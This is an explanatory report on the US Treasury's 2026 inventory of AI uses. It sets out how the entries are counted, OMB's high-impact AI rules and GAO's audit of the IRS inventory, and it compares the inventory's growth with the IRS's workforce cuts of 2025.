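# AI at the US Treasury and the IRS staff cuts

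## What did the Treasury publish in January 2026?

In January 2026 the US Department of the Treasury published a list of the ways it uses, or plans to use, artificial intelligence (AI). The list had 129 entries, up from 54 in the list for 2024. The Treasury pays the federal government's bills, borrows on its behalf and, through its bureaus, collects taxes and supervises national banks. Its largest bureau, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), processes tax returns, answers taxpayers' questions, audits returns and collects what people and companies owe.

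The IRS supplied 61 of the 129 listed uses, according to *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, an article from the federal technology news site FedScoop. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, came next with 26. The IRS has the largest share of the list but supplied only 12 of the 75 uses added since the previous year, because it had already listed 49. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from the advocacy group National Taxpayers Union, puts the IRS's count at 60.

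The list drew notice because the IRS had cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, as Heckman (2026) reported in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that spring that an "AI boom" would help make up for the cuts, and FedScoop treated the new list as a glimpse of how that was going. Agencies do not compile these lists to measure staffing, so how much readers can learn about lost workers from the number of entries depends on the rules for counting them.

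### Why the list exists

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, first required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress. The Treasury first asked its bureaus for entries in March 2022, according to its *Treasury EO13960 Consistency Plan*, and the IRS reported 10 uses that August. The IRS's entries appear in the Treasury's inventory because the IRS is part of the Treasury.

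Officials meant these public inventories to make government AI more transparent and to help agencies coordinate their work. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* described the early editions as often inconsistent and late, and sometimes wrong, but said the 2024 edition was generally better. Agencies across the government reported roughly 700 AI uses in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put the 2025 total at about 3,600. The Treasury's list grew by 139 percent, about twice as fast as the government-wide one.

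The current rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies use AI. On April 3, 2025, it issued the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which replaced one from the Biden administration. Agencies must inventory their AI uses at least once a year, send the inventory to OMB and post a public version on their websites. OMB also directs them to adopt AI faster, so an agency that wants to show progress has some reason to be generous in what it lists.

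### What counts as one entry

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives the detailed instructions for the January list. The list counts AI use cases. OMB defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. According to GAO, the IRS in practice defines it as one application of an AI technique to one business need.

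Each entry is a use case, not a computer program or a contract, and may draw on several models and data sets. Similar tools can also fill many entries. In June 2025, the IRS's internal inventory listed 11 voice bots and two chatbots for taxpayers, covering different tax topics, as 13 use cases. Each use case counts once regardless of size, so a prototype used by one analyst counts the same as an assistant that answers millions of calls.

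OMB states that no system is too simple to qualify as AI, whatever the size or type of its model. The main exclusion is software that only follows rules written by people, such as scripts that copy data from one form to another.

Each entry carries one of four stages of development:

- **Pre-deployment:** the agency is developing or acquiring the AI.
- **Pilot:** the agency is running it in a limited test.
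- **Deployed:** the agency has authorized it or is using it to support its work.
- **Retired:** the agency reported it the year before and has since stopped developing or using it.

Agencies must list a retired use once more, in the inventory after the year in which it was operational, and can then remove it. A total such as 129 can therefore include both tools that do not yet exist and tools that no longer run. FedScoop reported that about 9 percent of the uses in the 2025 inventories across the government were retired, and that most of the uses were in pre-deployment or pilot.

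Under the AI policy that the IRS (2026) adopted in February 2026, a use case reaches the pre-deployment stage when someone has documented its purpose and main requirements, the agency has allocated money or staff to it, and a responsible official has approved it.

Agencies report most AI uses individually, whether they built the AI, bought it or received it as a feature of other software. OMB tells them to include a use when they are unsure. It makes an exception to individual reporting for common commercial products, because it considers listing every instance impracticable. An agency can report a routine use of such a product once, however many of its offices rely on it. OMB lists twenty kinds of use that qualify, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents, summarizing long reports, generating code, sorting help desk tickets and unlocking a phone by face recognition. The IRS allows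 a single entry only when the AI comes inside an off-the-shelf product, matches one of the twenty kinds, and is neither high-impact nor substantially customized.

This arrangement distorts the count in a way that matters for staffing, because the AI that the most employees use may barely appear in it. OMB's deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given at least one big commercial chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025, according to FedScoop. A chatbot used for drafting and summaries can be covered by the collective list, while a tool still in development gets its own entry. The boundary between collective and individual entries is also loose in practice. The IRS's individual entries include a generative AI program for IT service desk tickets and a code assistant for software testing, both similar to items on OMB's collective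 list.

### What stays off the public list

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories. For other agencies, OMB exempts AI in national security systems and AI used for basic or applied research. Agencies must still include research AI if the research is meant to develop a particular application for the agency, if the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving it into operations.

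Agencies have always found it hard to decide which research uses of AI to count. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase reflected fuller reporting, including research entries it had previously left out, and no major change in actual use. That explanation can't be assumed to apply to the Treasury without evidence, but it shows that a count can rise sharply while actual use stays much the same.

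An agency must still send other uses to OMB but may withhold them from the public, for example if a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. If only some details are sensitive, OMB requires the agency to remove those and publish the rest. OMB also bars agencies from withholding a use merely because the public never encounters it, or to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. But under the IRS policy of February 2026, the project team must mark the whole entry as withheld if a reader would need a sensitive name or detail to understand the use.

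Roughly half of the IRS's AI work does not appear in the public inventory. GAO found that the agency's fuller internal inventory held 126 active use cases in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, which left 61 that the IRS could make public. The January figure is also 61, but the two sets may differ, because GAO counted active uses at midyear and the IRS asked its teams for comprehensive updates in August, before the Treasury submitted its list. The National Taxpayers Union welcomed the list as a step toward transparency but asked for a better explanation of how officials decide what to include.

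FedScoop reported that OMB guidance circulated in June 2025 told agencies to submit their inventories by November 4 and publish them by December 2. The first date fell during that autumn's 43-day government shutdown, and OMB moved the deadlines to December 22, 2025 and January 28, 2026. The list published in 2026 is therefore formally the 2025 inventory.

### High-impact AI

In each entry, the agency must state whether the use is high-impact, a designation that has legal consequences. This category replaced the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" labels. OMB defines high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; access to programs such as education, housing, credit and employment; access to critical government services; health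 and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; or strategic government assets, including sensitive information. A use can be high-impact even if a person reviews the output.

OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of AI use are high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for the decision. Several could arise at a tax agency, such as detecting fraudulent use of government services or deciding whom to hire and dismiss. The IRS added a sixteenth in its own policy, AI that "informs or influences" whether the IRS audits a taxpayer or which parts of a return the auditors examine. That wording is broader than "principal basis", but it only creates a presumption. The responsible official makes the final decision under OMB's narrower definition and can conclude in writing that the use is not high-impact, subject to review inside the agency.

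Critics have objected to the phrase "principal basis." Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, told FedScoop that it is an extremely narrow test, and that many agencies had cited it when they ruled that a presumed high-impact use was not high-impact. The 2025 inventories contained 110 such rulings. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, objected that AI is usually one part of a larger process that informs a human decision, so its exact weight can be very hard to establish. Friedler thought it much easier to ask whether AI is part of the process at all. This objection applies well to the IRS, where a model may score a return before an employee decides what to do with it.

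For uses that do qualify, OMB requires seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world results.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering purpose, data, possible harms and costs, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI.
3. Monitor performance and adverse effects once the AI is running.
4. Train the people who operate it to interpret its output.
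5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, and use it.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had done all this. If a use did not meet the requirements, they had to stop it safely. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where it can. The chief AI officer may also waive a practice that would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must then publish a summary of the reasons.

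The January list came out more than two months before the deadline, and a high-impact label on it is not evidence that the safeguards were in place. FedScoop reported that several agencies revised their inventories around April, and that some removed the label from certain uses. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that a watchdog was still finding inconsistencies that September in how the IRS tracked data quality checks on high-impact models.

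### One entry, field by field

For example, the IRS lists a tool called "Zero Paper AI Routing for Digitalization". It is one of two entries that the Treasury classifies as agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out several steps of a task by itself. The table compares the entry's content, as FedScoop reported it, with the main fields on OMB's form.

| Field | Content of the entry |
|---|---|
| Bureau | IRS |
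| Stage of development | Pre-deployment |
| AI classification | Agentic AI |
| Purpose | Deciding where taxpayers' mail should go after scanning |
| Outputs | Routing decisions, or "routing logic dictionaries" |
| Expected benefits | Fewer bottlenecks and errors, better pattern recognition, capacity for large volumes, easy adjustment when other systems change |

The entry shows that the IRS wants software to sort its scanned mail but was not yet using it in January 2026. OMB's form also has fields for the vendor, training data, handling of personal information and use of demographic variables, though not every field is required for every entry.

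The form has no fields for spending, the number of employees who use a tool, hours saved, or accuracy. The benefits field covers expected benefits, so it contains a forecast by the people who propose the tool. Some agencies give user numbers in the collective list. For example, the Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* has a column there for estimated licenses or users of common commercial products. Full individual entries have no equivalent field.

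The entry also omits the state of scanning at the IRS, which matters because the tool can only route mail that has already been scanned. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the independent watchdog over the IRS, reported that by May 2025 contractors had scanned nearly 517,000, or about 5 percent, of the 9.8 million paper copies of three major tax forms received that filing season (TIGTA 2026). In April 2025 the IRS was ordered to stop work on its in-house paperless system and begin a new Zero Paper initiative. By the time the January list appeared, the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office inside the IRS, had told Congress that mostly paperless processing would be "unattainable" in 2026. Trouble with vendors had sent most paper returns back to manual processing.

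The available AI spending figures are totals that don't show the cost of individual tools, such as the one that routes mail. The IRS's research and analytics unit, which builds many of the agency's models, estimated that it spent over $28 million on AI in fiscal year 2025 and would spend another $32 million in 2026. GAO notes that these estimates leave out maintenance and certain staff costs, and that the staff costs alone could add more than 30 percent.

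Better information should exist for high-impact uses, because OMB requires an impact assessment that covers direct costs and expected savings and compares the AI with the agency's existing process. That is close to what someone asking about replaced labor would want. However, the inventory records only whether the agency has completed the assessment, in one of nine extra fields that apply to high-impact uses after full deployment. The IRS's other agentic entry, a tool for checking the code that runs its cloud computing, is labeled high-impact but was still in pre-deployment, so none of the nine fields applied to it. Its description also shows how little a free-text field can convey. The IRS wrote that the tool "delivers recommendations, explanations, generated artifacts, and bounded decisions across L1–L3", although OMB had instructed agencies to use plain language and define their acronyms.

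### Who keeps the list

Two Treasury documents, both dated September 2025 and published that December, divide responsibility for the department's AI uses. The department's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) assigns each bureau to identify its own AI use cases and assess their risks, through its representatives on an AI Council that meets monthly. A central AI Transformation Office keeps the official inventory and is responsible for consistency. The AI Governance Board, made up of senior leaders, reviews which uses count as high-impact and can reclassify them. The department wrote that it did not expect to need any waivers.

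The companion document, *U.S. Department of the Treasury’s AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), makes the AI Council accountable for managing the inventory. The Governance Board oversees high-impact uses, while bureaus manage the rest and report on them to the Council.

Under IRS policy, the team that runs a project enters it in the internal inventory, updates the entry when something important changes and checks it at least once a year. The agency's chief data and analytics officer oversees the collection and coordinates what goes to the Treasury for publication. The quality of the public list therefore depends largely on what project teams write about their own work. GAO found AI tools missing from the IRS's part of the records, although the Treasury Department calls its inventory comprehensive and regularly audited.

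As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have published rules for a 2026 inventory, so the 2025 guidance remains the latest known. OMB may have shared rules with agencies without publishing them, since the 2025 instructions were circulating among agencies by June of that year without appearing online. Either way, the Act and M-25-21 still require an inventory every year.

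## Where did the rise from 54 to 129 come from?

Most of the added entries came from parts of the Treasury other than the IRS. Between the December 2024 and January 2026 lists, the IRS went from 49 entries to 61, an increase of 24 percent, and the rest of the department went from 5 to 68. The IRS accounted for 12 of the 75 added entries, or 16 percent, and its share of the whole list fell from 91 percent to 47 percent.

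| Part of the Treasury | 2024 list | January 2026 list | Change | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | 49 | 61 | +12 | 16% |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | 0 to 5 | 26 | +21 to +26 | 28% to 35% |
| All other bureaus and offices | 0 to 5 | 42 | +37 to +42 | 49% to 56% |
| Total | 54 | 129 | +75 | 100% |

The table gives ranges because FedScoop reported the OCC's count only for the new list. The bureaus outside the IRS had five entries in total in 2024, so the OCC had at most five then and has since added at least 21, more than the IRS added. The OCC had the second-largest number of entries after the IRS, so the other 42 must come from at least two more bureaus or offices.

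The IRS accounted for 12 of the 75 additional entries. FedScoop described the department's growth as "fueled in large part by the IRS and its 61 use cases", but 61 is the IRS's total, not its increase. If every other bureau had stayed at its 2024 level, the Treasury would have had 66 entries, up 22 percent. If only the IRS had stayed level, the total would still have more than doubled, to 117. Using the National Taxpayers Union's count of 60 for the IRS would reduce the agency's share of the increase from 16 to 15 percent.

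The starting figure of 54 is reliable, because OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which combines the agencies' lists for that year, gives the same number. The figure of 129 comes from FedScoop, which reported it the week the Treasury released its list. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* combines the lists that agencies had posted, and officials last updated it on April 14, 2026, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Several agencies had revised their entries by then, so the Treasury's total in that inventory may not be exactly 129.

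### Why the other bureaus' count jumped

The Treasury did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment, and the evidence on why the other bureaus went from 5 entries to 68 is indirect. Much of it suggests that five was too low. In OMB's 2024 file, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and supervises banks, had 55 entries, one more than the entire Treasury. The Federal Reserve Board had 50. The OCC, which does similar work, had at most five. Its 26 entries in January 2026 are still about half of what either regulator had listed a year earlier.

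Some of these bureaus had also been experimenting with AI for years. The Treasury Department's *Agency Inventory of Use Cases* (2023) includes a trial at the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints the country's banknotes. The bureau wanted to predict how many days after approving a purchase order it would receive the item. It used multiple linear regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a quantity from several factors.

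The count also depends on the reporting rules. GAO notes that agencies had to list all regression models in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024, so a bureau could drop a model like the one above from its list while still using it. Under the policy behind the 2025 inventory, no system is too simple to count as AI, which may have brought some of these models back.

OMB also narrowed the exemption for research in its 2025 guidance, which added a requirement to list research meant to develop a particular AI application for the agency. A tool in early development could therefore be exempt one year and reportable the next, with no change in the work.

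Other changes point to growth in actual use. In August 2025, the Treasury's chief information officer directed all of the department's IT organizations to build approved AI tools into their work immediately, according to GAO. The directive called "reflexive" use of AI a baseline expectation. Bureaus then had four months before the inventory was due, and a pilot that began in that time would count as an entry. The department's *Treasury AI Strategy* also describes a new shared services center meant to give all bureaus faster access to a common set of AI tools. Congress had only recently approved the center when the department wrote the strategy in September 2025, so the center probably contributed little to the January list.

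The order to use more AI also gave bureaus a reason to report more of it, and the department was organizing its reporting under its compliance plan at the same time. Nobody has published how many of the 63 added entries are new tools and how many are existing tools reported for the first time. The low starting point and the wider rules suggest that changes in reporting explain a substantial part of the rise.

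### GAO's audit of the IRS

The evidence on the IRS is much better, because GAO has audited the agency's use of AI. Representatives Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez requested the audit. GAO worked on it from April 2024 to March 2026 and published it on March 24, 2026, as report GAO-26-107522. The auditors examined how the IRS uses AI and how changes in its resources could affect that use. They also assessed the quality of its AI inventory and how it manages AI investments across the agency.

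They analyzed the IRS's internal inventories from 2022 to 2025 and the lists that the Treasury published from 2022 to 2024. Most of their statistics come from the June 2025 internal inventory. They checked the records for blank fields, possible duplicates and inconsistent dates, then searched documents and interviewed officials to find AI tools missing from the inventory. They also spoke to staff in research, IT, procurement and human resources, and to the Treasury's chief information officer.

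GAO found errors and omissions but judged the inventories reliable enough to describe how the IRS uses AI. It did not check every entry for accuracy, and it generally did not assess the list the Treasury published in January 2026.

The IRS reported 10 AI uses in August 2022, in its first public list. By late 2024 its internal inventory held 107, while the public list had 49. By June 2025 the internal count had reached 126. The IRS had marked 46 of these as sensitive, 10 as exempt research and nine as both, which left 61 that it could publish.

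The June inventory is also the best guide to how far along the IRS's tools were, since neither FedScoop nor the National Taxpayers Union broke the January list down by stage of development. The June inventory used an older set of stages, which GAO grouped into "in development" (from first approval to final testing) and "in operation".

| Purpose | In development | In operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
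| Internal efficiency | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| Tax compliance and fraud detection | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Taxpayer services | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Total | 77 | 49 | 126 |

The IRS was still developing 61 percent of its AI uses. Taxpayer services, the smallest group, was the only one with most of its tools in operation. Project teams chose one purpose for each entry even when several applied, so the boundaries between the groups are rough.

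### New tools and late paperwork

GAO attributes changes in the IRS's count to four causes:

- The IRS started using more AI.
- It identified AI that it already had but had not recorded.
- It ended projects, or found that entries did not involve AI.
- Federal rules on what to report changed.

There is good evidence that the IRS started many new projects. It began 84 of the 126 uses between June 2022 and June 2025. Officials told GAO that in those years AI had become mature enough for general use and easier for federal agencies to obtain. The rise also coincided with extra money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which originally gave the IRS about $79 billion over several years.

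But the IRS had begun the other 42 uses earlier, two of them in 2008, and its first list had only 10 entries. GAO counted 43 uses that the IRS started before August 2022 but did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. That equals more than a third of the net rise of 116 between the first list and June 2025.

The delays continued after 2022. The IRS recorded another 27 uses several months after starting them, and 11 took one to two years or longer. For example, the agency began work in November 2022 on a tool to identify system users who might be insider threats, but the tool did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing requirements and the time it took to explain them within the agency.

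Late recording may also explain around half of the net growth in the period closest to the January list. The internal count rose by 19 between December 2024 and June 2025. GAO found that in those months the IRS added 10 AI uses that it already had under existing contracts.

Corrections can raise or lower the total. The IRS deleted some entries because teams had mistaken ordinary software for AI, and it split others that turned out to cover several uses. In June 2025 it had nine permanently retired uses and 14 paused ones, which GAO left out of the 126.

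### Two different sets of 61

According to GAO, only 25 of the 61 uses that the IRS could have published in June 2025 appear among the individual entries that the Treasury published. IRS officials said that the Treasury, or the IRS teams responsible for the tools, had asked to withhold some of the other 36. These 61 uses are therefore mostly different from the 61 that FedScoop counted in January.

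By FedScoop's count, the January list must include 36 IRS entries that were not among the publishable entries in June. The IRS may have started some of those projects after June. Others could be older tools that it had marked as sensitive or as exempt research, including research that the new rules made reportable. Some may also be retired tools, because the public list includes them while GAO counted only active uses.

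The IRS's rise of 12 is therefore the net result of many additions and removals. If the Treasury had published all 61 of June's entries along with the 36 others, the IRS would have had 97 entries. Its increase would have been 48, or 43 percent of a larger Treasury increase. The IRS may have canceled some of the missing projects or reported them collectively, so 97 is probably too high. Still, decisions about which entries to withhold can change the result considerably. The IRS supplied 16 percent of the growth in the published list, but its share of the growth in the Treasury's use of AI may have been larger.

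Individual entries are hard to follow from one list to the next. The IRS's 2024 list included a "collections chatbot" and a tool for transcribing law enforcement recordings, but FedScoop searched the new IRS entries for "collections" and "enforcement" and found nothing. If the IRS had stopped using the tools, it should have listed them once more as retired. It may have renamed or withheld them, or moved the transcription tool to the collective list for common commercial products.

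### Which IRS count is right?

There are several counts of the IRS's AI uses, and most are compatible because they cover different things. A spreadsheet that GAO (2026) released with the audit gives details of 57 uses that the IRS could make public as of June 2025, four fewer than the audit's own figure of 61.

| Count | What it covers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First public list | August 2022 | GAO |
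| 49 | IRS entries in the Treasury's public list | December 2024 | GAO |
| 107 | Internal inventory | Late 2024 | GAO |
| 126 | Active uses in the internal inventory | June 2025 | GAO |
| 61 | Active uses that the IRS could publish | June 2025 | GAO |
| 57 | Publishable uses in the spreadsheet | June 2025 | GAO |
| 61 | IRS entries in the Treasury's public list | January 2026 | FedScoop |
| 60 | The same entries | January 2026 | National Taxpayers Union |
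| 68 | Treasury entries from outside the IRS | January 2026 | Calculated from FedScoop |

Only the 60 and the 61 for January 2026 conflict, since both describe the same list. The National Taxpayers Union wrote of "sixty different uses" without explaining its count, and may have rounded. The 68 is not an IRS figure, though it is close enough to the others to be mistaken for one.

The IRS's total has probably grown since June 2025, when its internal inventory had 126 active uses, or 149 including retired and paused projects. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, summarized a TIGTA report of September 2026 as showing that the IRS has "hundreds of uses" for AI. Bracken's article on the same report gives no total. If "hundreds" is meant literally, the inventory has grown well beyond its June 2025 size. But the word is too vague to calculate a growth rate from, and it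 doesn't show how many of those uses the public can see.

### The federal total

The Treasury's list grew in a year when most agencies reported more AI. The government-wide inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries. Government Executive put the increase over 2024 at 105 percent, while FedScoop put it at nearly 70 percent. Both calculations are correct, but they use different versions of the 2024 file.

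The larger one starts from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) as it stood on December 17, 2024, one day after agencies' submissions were due, when it had 1,757 entries from 37 agencies. OMB kept adding late submissions, and by January 23, 2025 the file had 2,133 entries from 41 agencies. The four added agencies were the departments of Justice, Transportation and Education and the National Credit Union Administration, and their 376 entries account for the entire difference between the two totals. The complete file is the right basis for comparison, so the increase was 69 percent.

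The two outlets also disagree with each other about which agency caused the growth. Government Executive wrote that the Department of Health and Human Services "drove the growth". That department has the longest list, with 447 entries, but, like the IRS, it did not add the most. It added 176 of the 1,478 new entries, while NASA added 407 and the Department of Energy added 261.

NASA attributed its jump to fuller reporting, and without NASA the federal increase falls from 69 percent to 51 percent. The Department of Energy's numbers should also be read with caution. FedScoop reported that the department's count rose in 2023 after a clarification of what counted as research, fell the next year, and then more than quadrupled in 2025. The Treasury's 75 added entries made up about 5 percent of the federal increase.

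The most detailed study of these inventories is Valerie Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026). It compares the inventories from 2023 to 2025 and draws on federal job postings, policy documents and interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies. Wirtschafter concluded that clearer reporting instructions and real expansion probably each explain some of the growth, but did not estimate how much.

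Brookings found that agencies with more than 15,000 employees averaged 211 entries in 2025, up from 114 in 2024. The Treasury is large enough to belong in that group. Its 54 entries in 2024 were less than half the average, and its 129 in 2025 were about three-fifths. This is consistent with the department partly catching up with its peers, either in using AI or in reporting it. Across the federal government, nearly 60 percent of entries with a known stage were pilots or in pre-deployment.

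Wirtschafter also tried to match individual uses from one year to the next by agency and name. That worked for slightly more than 1,000, about half of the 2024 entries. The rest may have ended, or agencies may have renamed or withheld them. Many agencies do not keep a permanent identification number for each use, which makes it hard to tell a new tool from an old one with a new name.

The matched entries do show how agencies applied the new high-impact label. Brookings found that 85 percent of the uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 were labeled high-impact in 2025. Another 32 lost their special status, more than half because the agency decided the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Eight uses that had no special status in 2024 were labeled high-impact in 2025.

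The agencies reported all of these figures themselves, and Brookings reports that some offices were unsure what to include or how much detail to give. The inventories also leave out any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative the Trump administration launched in early 2025. DOGE was active at the IRS, where the Treasury's chief information officer also served as DOGE's official, according to GAO. Any AI it used there would be missing from both the 61 and the 129.

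## How many staff has the IRS lost?

The IRS had about 103,000 employees in February 2025, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2025), its first on the cuts. By the start of the 2026 filing season (January to mid-April, when most people file their tax returns), it had roughly 74,000, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026). The total has changed little since. In August 2026 the IRS expected to end the year with 74,000 employees, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *'It’s hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was'*.

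The counts between those dates do not fall steadily. FedScoop took an exact figure for May 2025 from TIGTA's data, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) gave one for June. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service's Readiness for the 2026 Filing Season* (Tengesdal, 2026) gives a higher figure than either for October, taken from IRS personnel records.

| Date | Employees | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
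| October 2021 | 81,492 | Everyone on the rolls | Tengesdal |
| October 2024 | 100,435 | Everyone on the rolls | Tengesdal |
| January 2025 | About 102,000 | Staff before the cuts | Taxpayer Advocate Service |
| February 2025 | About 103,000 | Staff before the cuts | TIGTA |
| May 2025 | 77,428 | Leaves out people who had agreed to go | FedScoop |
| June 2025 | Fewer than 76,000 | Leaves out people who had agreed to go | Taxpayer Advocate Service |
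| October 2025 | 81,456 | Everyone on the rolls | Tengesdal |
| December 2025 | Roughly 74,000 | Staff before the 2026 filing season | Taxpayer Advocate Service |
| End of 2026 | 74,000 | Forecast by the IRS | Rogelberg |

### Why the percentages differ

The apparent recovery between June and October 2025 comes mostly from how staff were counted. Most of the people leaving had accepted deferred resignation, which let them stop working but stay on the payroll. Their official separation date was typically September 30, according to GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting*. TIGTA and the Taxpayer Advocate subtracted these people in the spring, as TheTaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress* explains for the June figure. Tengesdal counted everyone on the rolls in the week ending October 4, which still included September 30. People who planned to retire by the end of December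 could also stay on paid leave until then. New customer service staff had begun to arrive in September as well.

Sources also use different start and end dates. Tengesdal's figures show a 19 percent fall between October 2024 and October 2025, which others round to 20. The Taxpayer Advocate's figures show a fall of 26 percent between January and June 2025, and 27 percent by December 18. TIGTA's June *Snapshot Report* (2026) covers January 2025 to January 10, 2026. In that period 31,273 people left, about 30 percent of the workforce, but the IRS also hired about 2,000, so the net fall was 28 percent. *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* (Cohn, 2026) rounds the 30 percent up to "nearly a third".

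The percentage lost also depends on the starting month. A fall to 74,000 employees is a 28 percent drop from February 2025 but a 26 percent drop from the previous October. The IRS had more employees in February, perhaps partly because it hires extra people for the filing season. TIGTA's snapshots do not separate seasonal from permanent staff, so nobody can correct for this precisely.

The net loss of 28 percent is the most useful figure for judging whether AI can replace the lost workers. It means the IRS had about 29,000 fewer people in January 2026 than a year earlier. TIGTA took the data from the IRS's personnel office and did not independently validate them, but the result agrees with the Taxpayer Advocate's count of roughly 74,000 employees.

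### How people left

More than two-thirds of those who left took deferred resignation. TIGTA divides the 31,273 departures as follows:

| Way of leaving | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury deferred resignation program, April 2025 | 17,115 | 55% |
| Resignation, retirement, dismissal and other exits without an incentive | 8,004 | 26% |
| Government-wide deferred resignation program, January 2025 | 4,528 | 14% |
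| Buyout | 1,622 | 5% |
| Small third deferred resignation program, autumn 2025 | 4 | Under 1% |
| Total | 31,273 | 100% |

The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, announced the first deferred resignation program in January 2025. Employees who accepted kept their pay and benefits until September 30. Managers could put them on paid administrative leave, but the IRS kept staff in critical filing season jobs at work until at least May 15. The Treasury made a similar offer in April, and more than 23,000 IRS employees applied. The buyout was a lump sum of up to $25,000. The IRS also lowered the age and service requirements for retirement, but employees who retired early also had to take either the Treasury offer or a buyout, so the table has no separate row for them.

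These departures were only partly voluntary, because the IRS made the offers while it was dismissing people and preparing layoffs. In February and March 2025 it sent dismissal notices to 7,315 probationary employees, including some IT specialists and data scientists. Most had worked there for a year or less. The IRS cited performance as the reason, but several senior IRS officials objected that many recipients had no documented performance problems.

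Federal courts ordered the government to reinstate probationary employees that March. The IRS took them back but put them on administrative leave, and higher courts paused the orders. In May, IRS and Treasury leaders decided to bring back to full work everyone who had not resigned or accepted an offer to leave. By January 2026, 2,835 of the 7,315 employees were back at work and the IRS was rehiring another 61. The other 4,419 had left, 3,237 of them with an incentive. About one in seven of the people who left the IRS had first received a dismissal notice.

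The IRS completed none of its formal layoffs. It sent layoff notices to 294 people in three offices in April 2025, and to another 1,313 during that autumn's government shutdown, including 489 in IT. It canceled both rounds because of court orders. Some recipients had already taken an incentive to leave.

The IRS replaced few of the staff who left. A hiring freeze began in January 2025, although the IRS later obtained an exception for customer service staff, according to *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service*, by TIGTA's acting inspector general (Hill, 2025). In February, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to prepare for large-scale layoffs and to plan to hire no more than one person for every four who left. By January 2026, the IRS had hired far fewer than that limit allowed, about one person for every 16 who left.

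### Which jobs the IRS lost

Revenue agents, who audit people and businesses, and tax examiners, who review and process returns, left at above-average rates. The number of revenue agents fell by 33 percent and the number of tax examiners by 32 percent. Cohn puts the losses at 3,864 revenue agents and 5,001 tax examiners.

In March 2025, TIGTA reported that the IRS had lost 31 percent of its revenue agents, counting every probationary employee with a dismissal notice as gone. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2025) of July, which covered departures up to May, put the loss at 26 percent. The figure probably fell because probationary employees had been reinstated. It later rose to 33 percent as more agents left.

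Customer service lost a smaller share of its staff, but more people. By May 2025, 23 percent of contact representatives, who mainly help taxpayers by telephone, had left or agreed to leave, a total of 5,931 people. The Taxpayer Services unit, which employs most of the staff who answer questions and process returns, had lost 11,330 people by January 2026, more than a third of all departures from the IRS. Criminal investigation had one of the smaller reductions, which the Taxpayer Advocate expected in June 2025 to be about 10 percent.

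Published figures for IT range from 16 to 42 percent:

- Tengesdal's 16 percent compares the rolls in October 2024, when the IT unit had 8,504 employees, with those in October 2025, when it had 7,135. It does not describe the position in January 2026.
- TIGTA's 29 percent covers the 2,497 IT employees who left the IRS or accepted an incentive by January 2026.
- TIGTA's 42 percent adds 1,143 IT employees whom the IRS moved to the chief operating officer's staff in a reorganization. They left the IT unit but not the agency.

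The 29 percent is the best measure of how many IT staff the IRS as a whole lost, and the 42 percent shows how much the IT unit shrank. FedScoop wrote in July 2025 that just over 2,100 employees remained in the unit, but that must be roughly the number who had gone, since the unit still had more than 7,000 people on its rolls in October.

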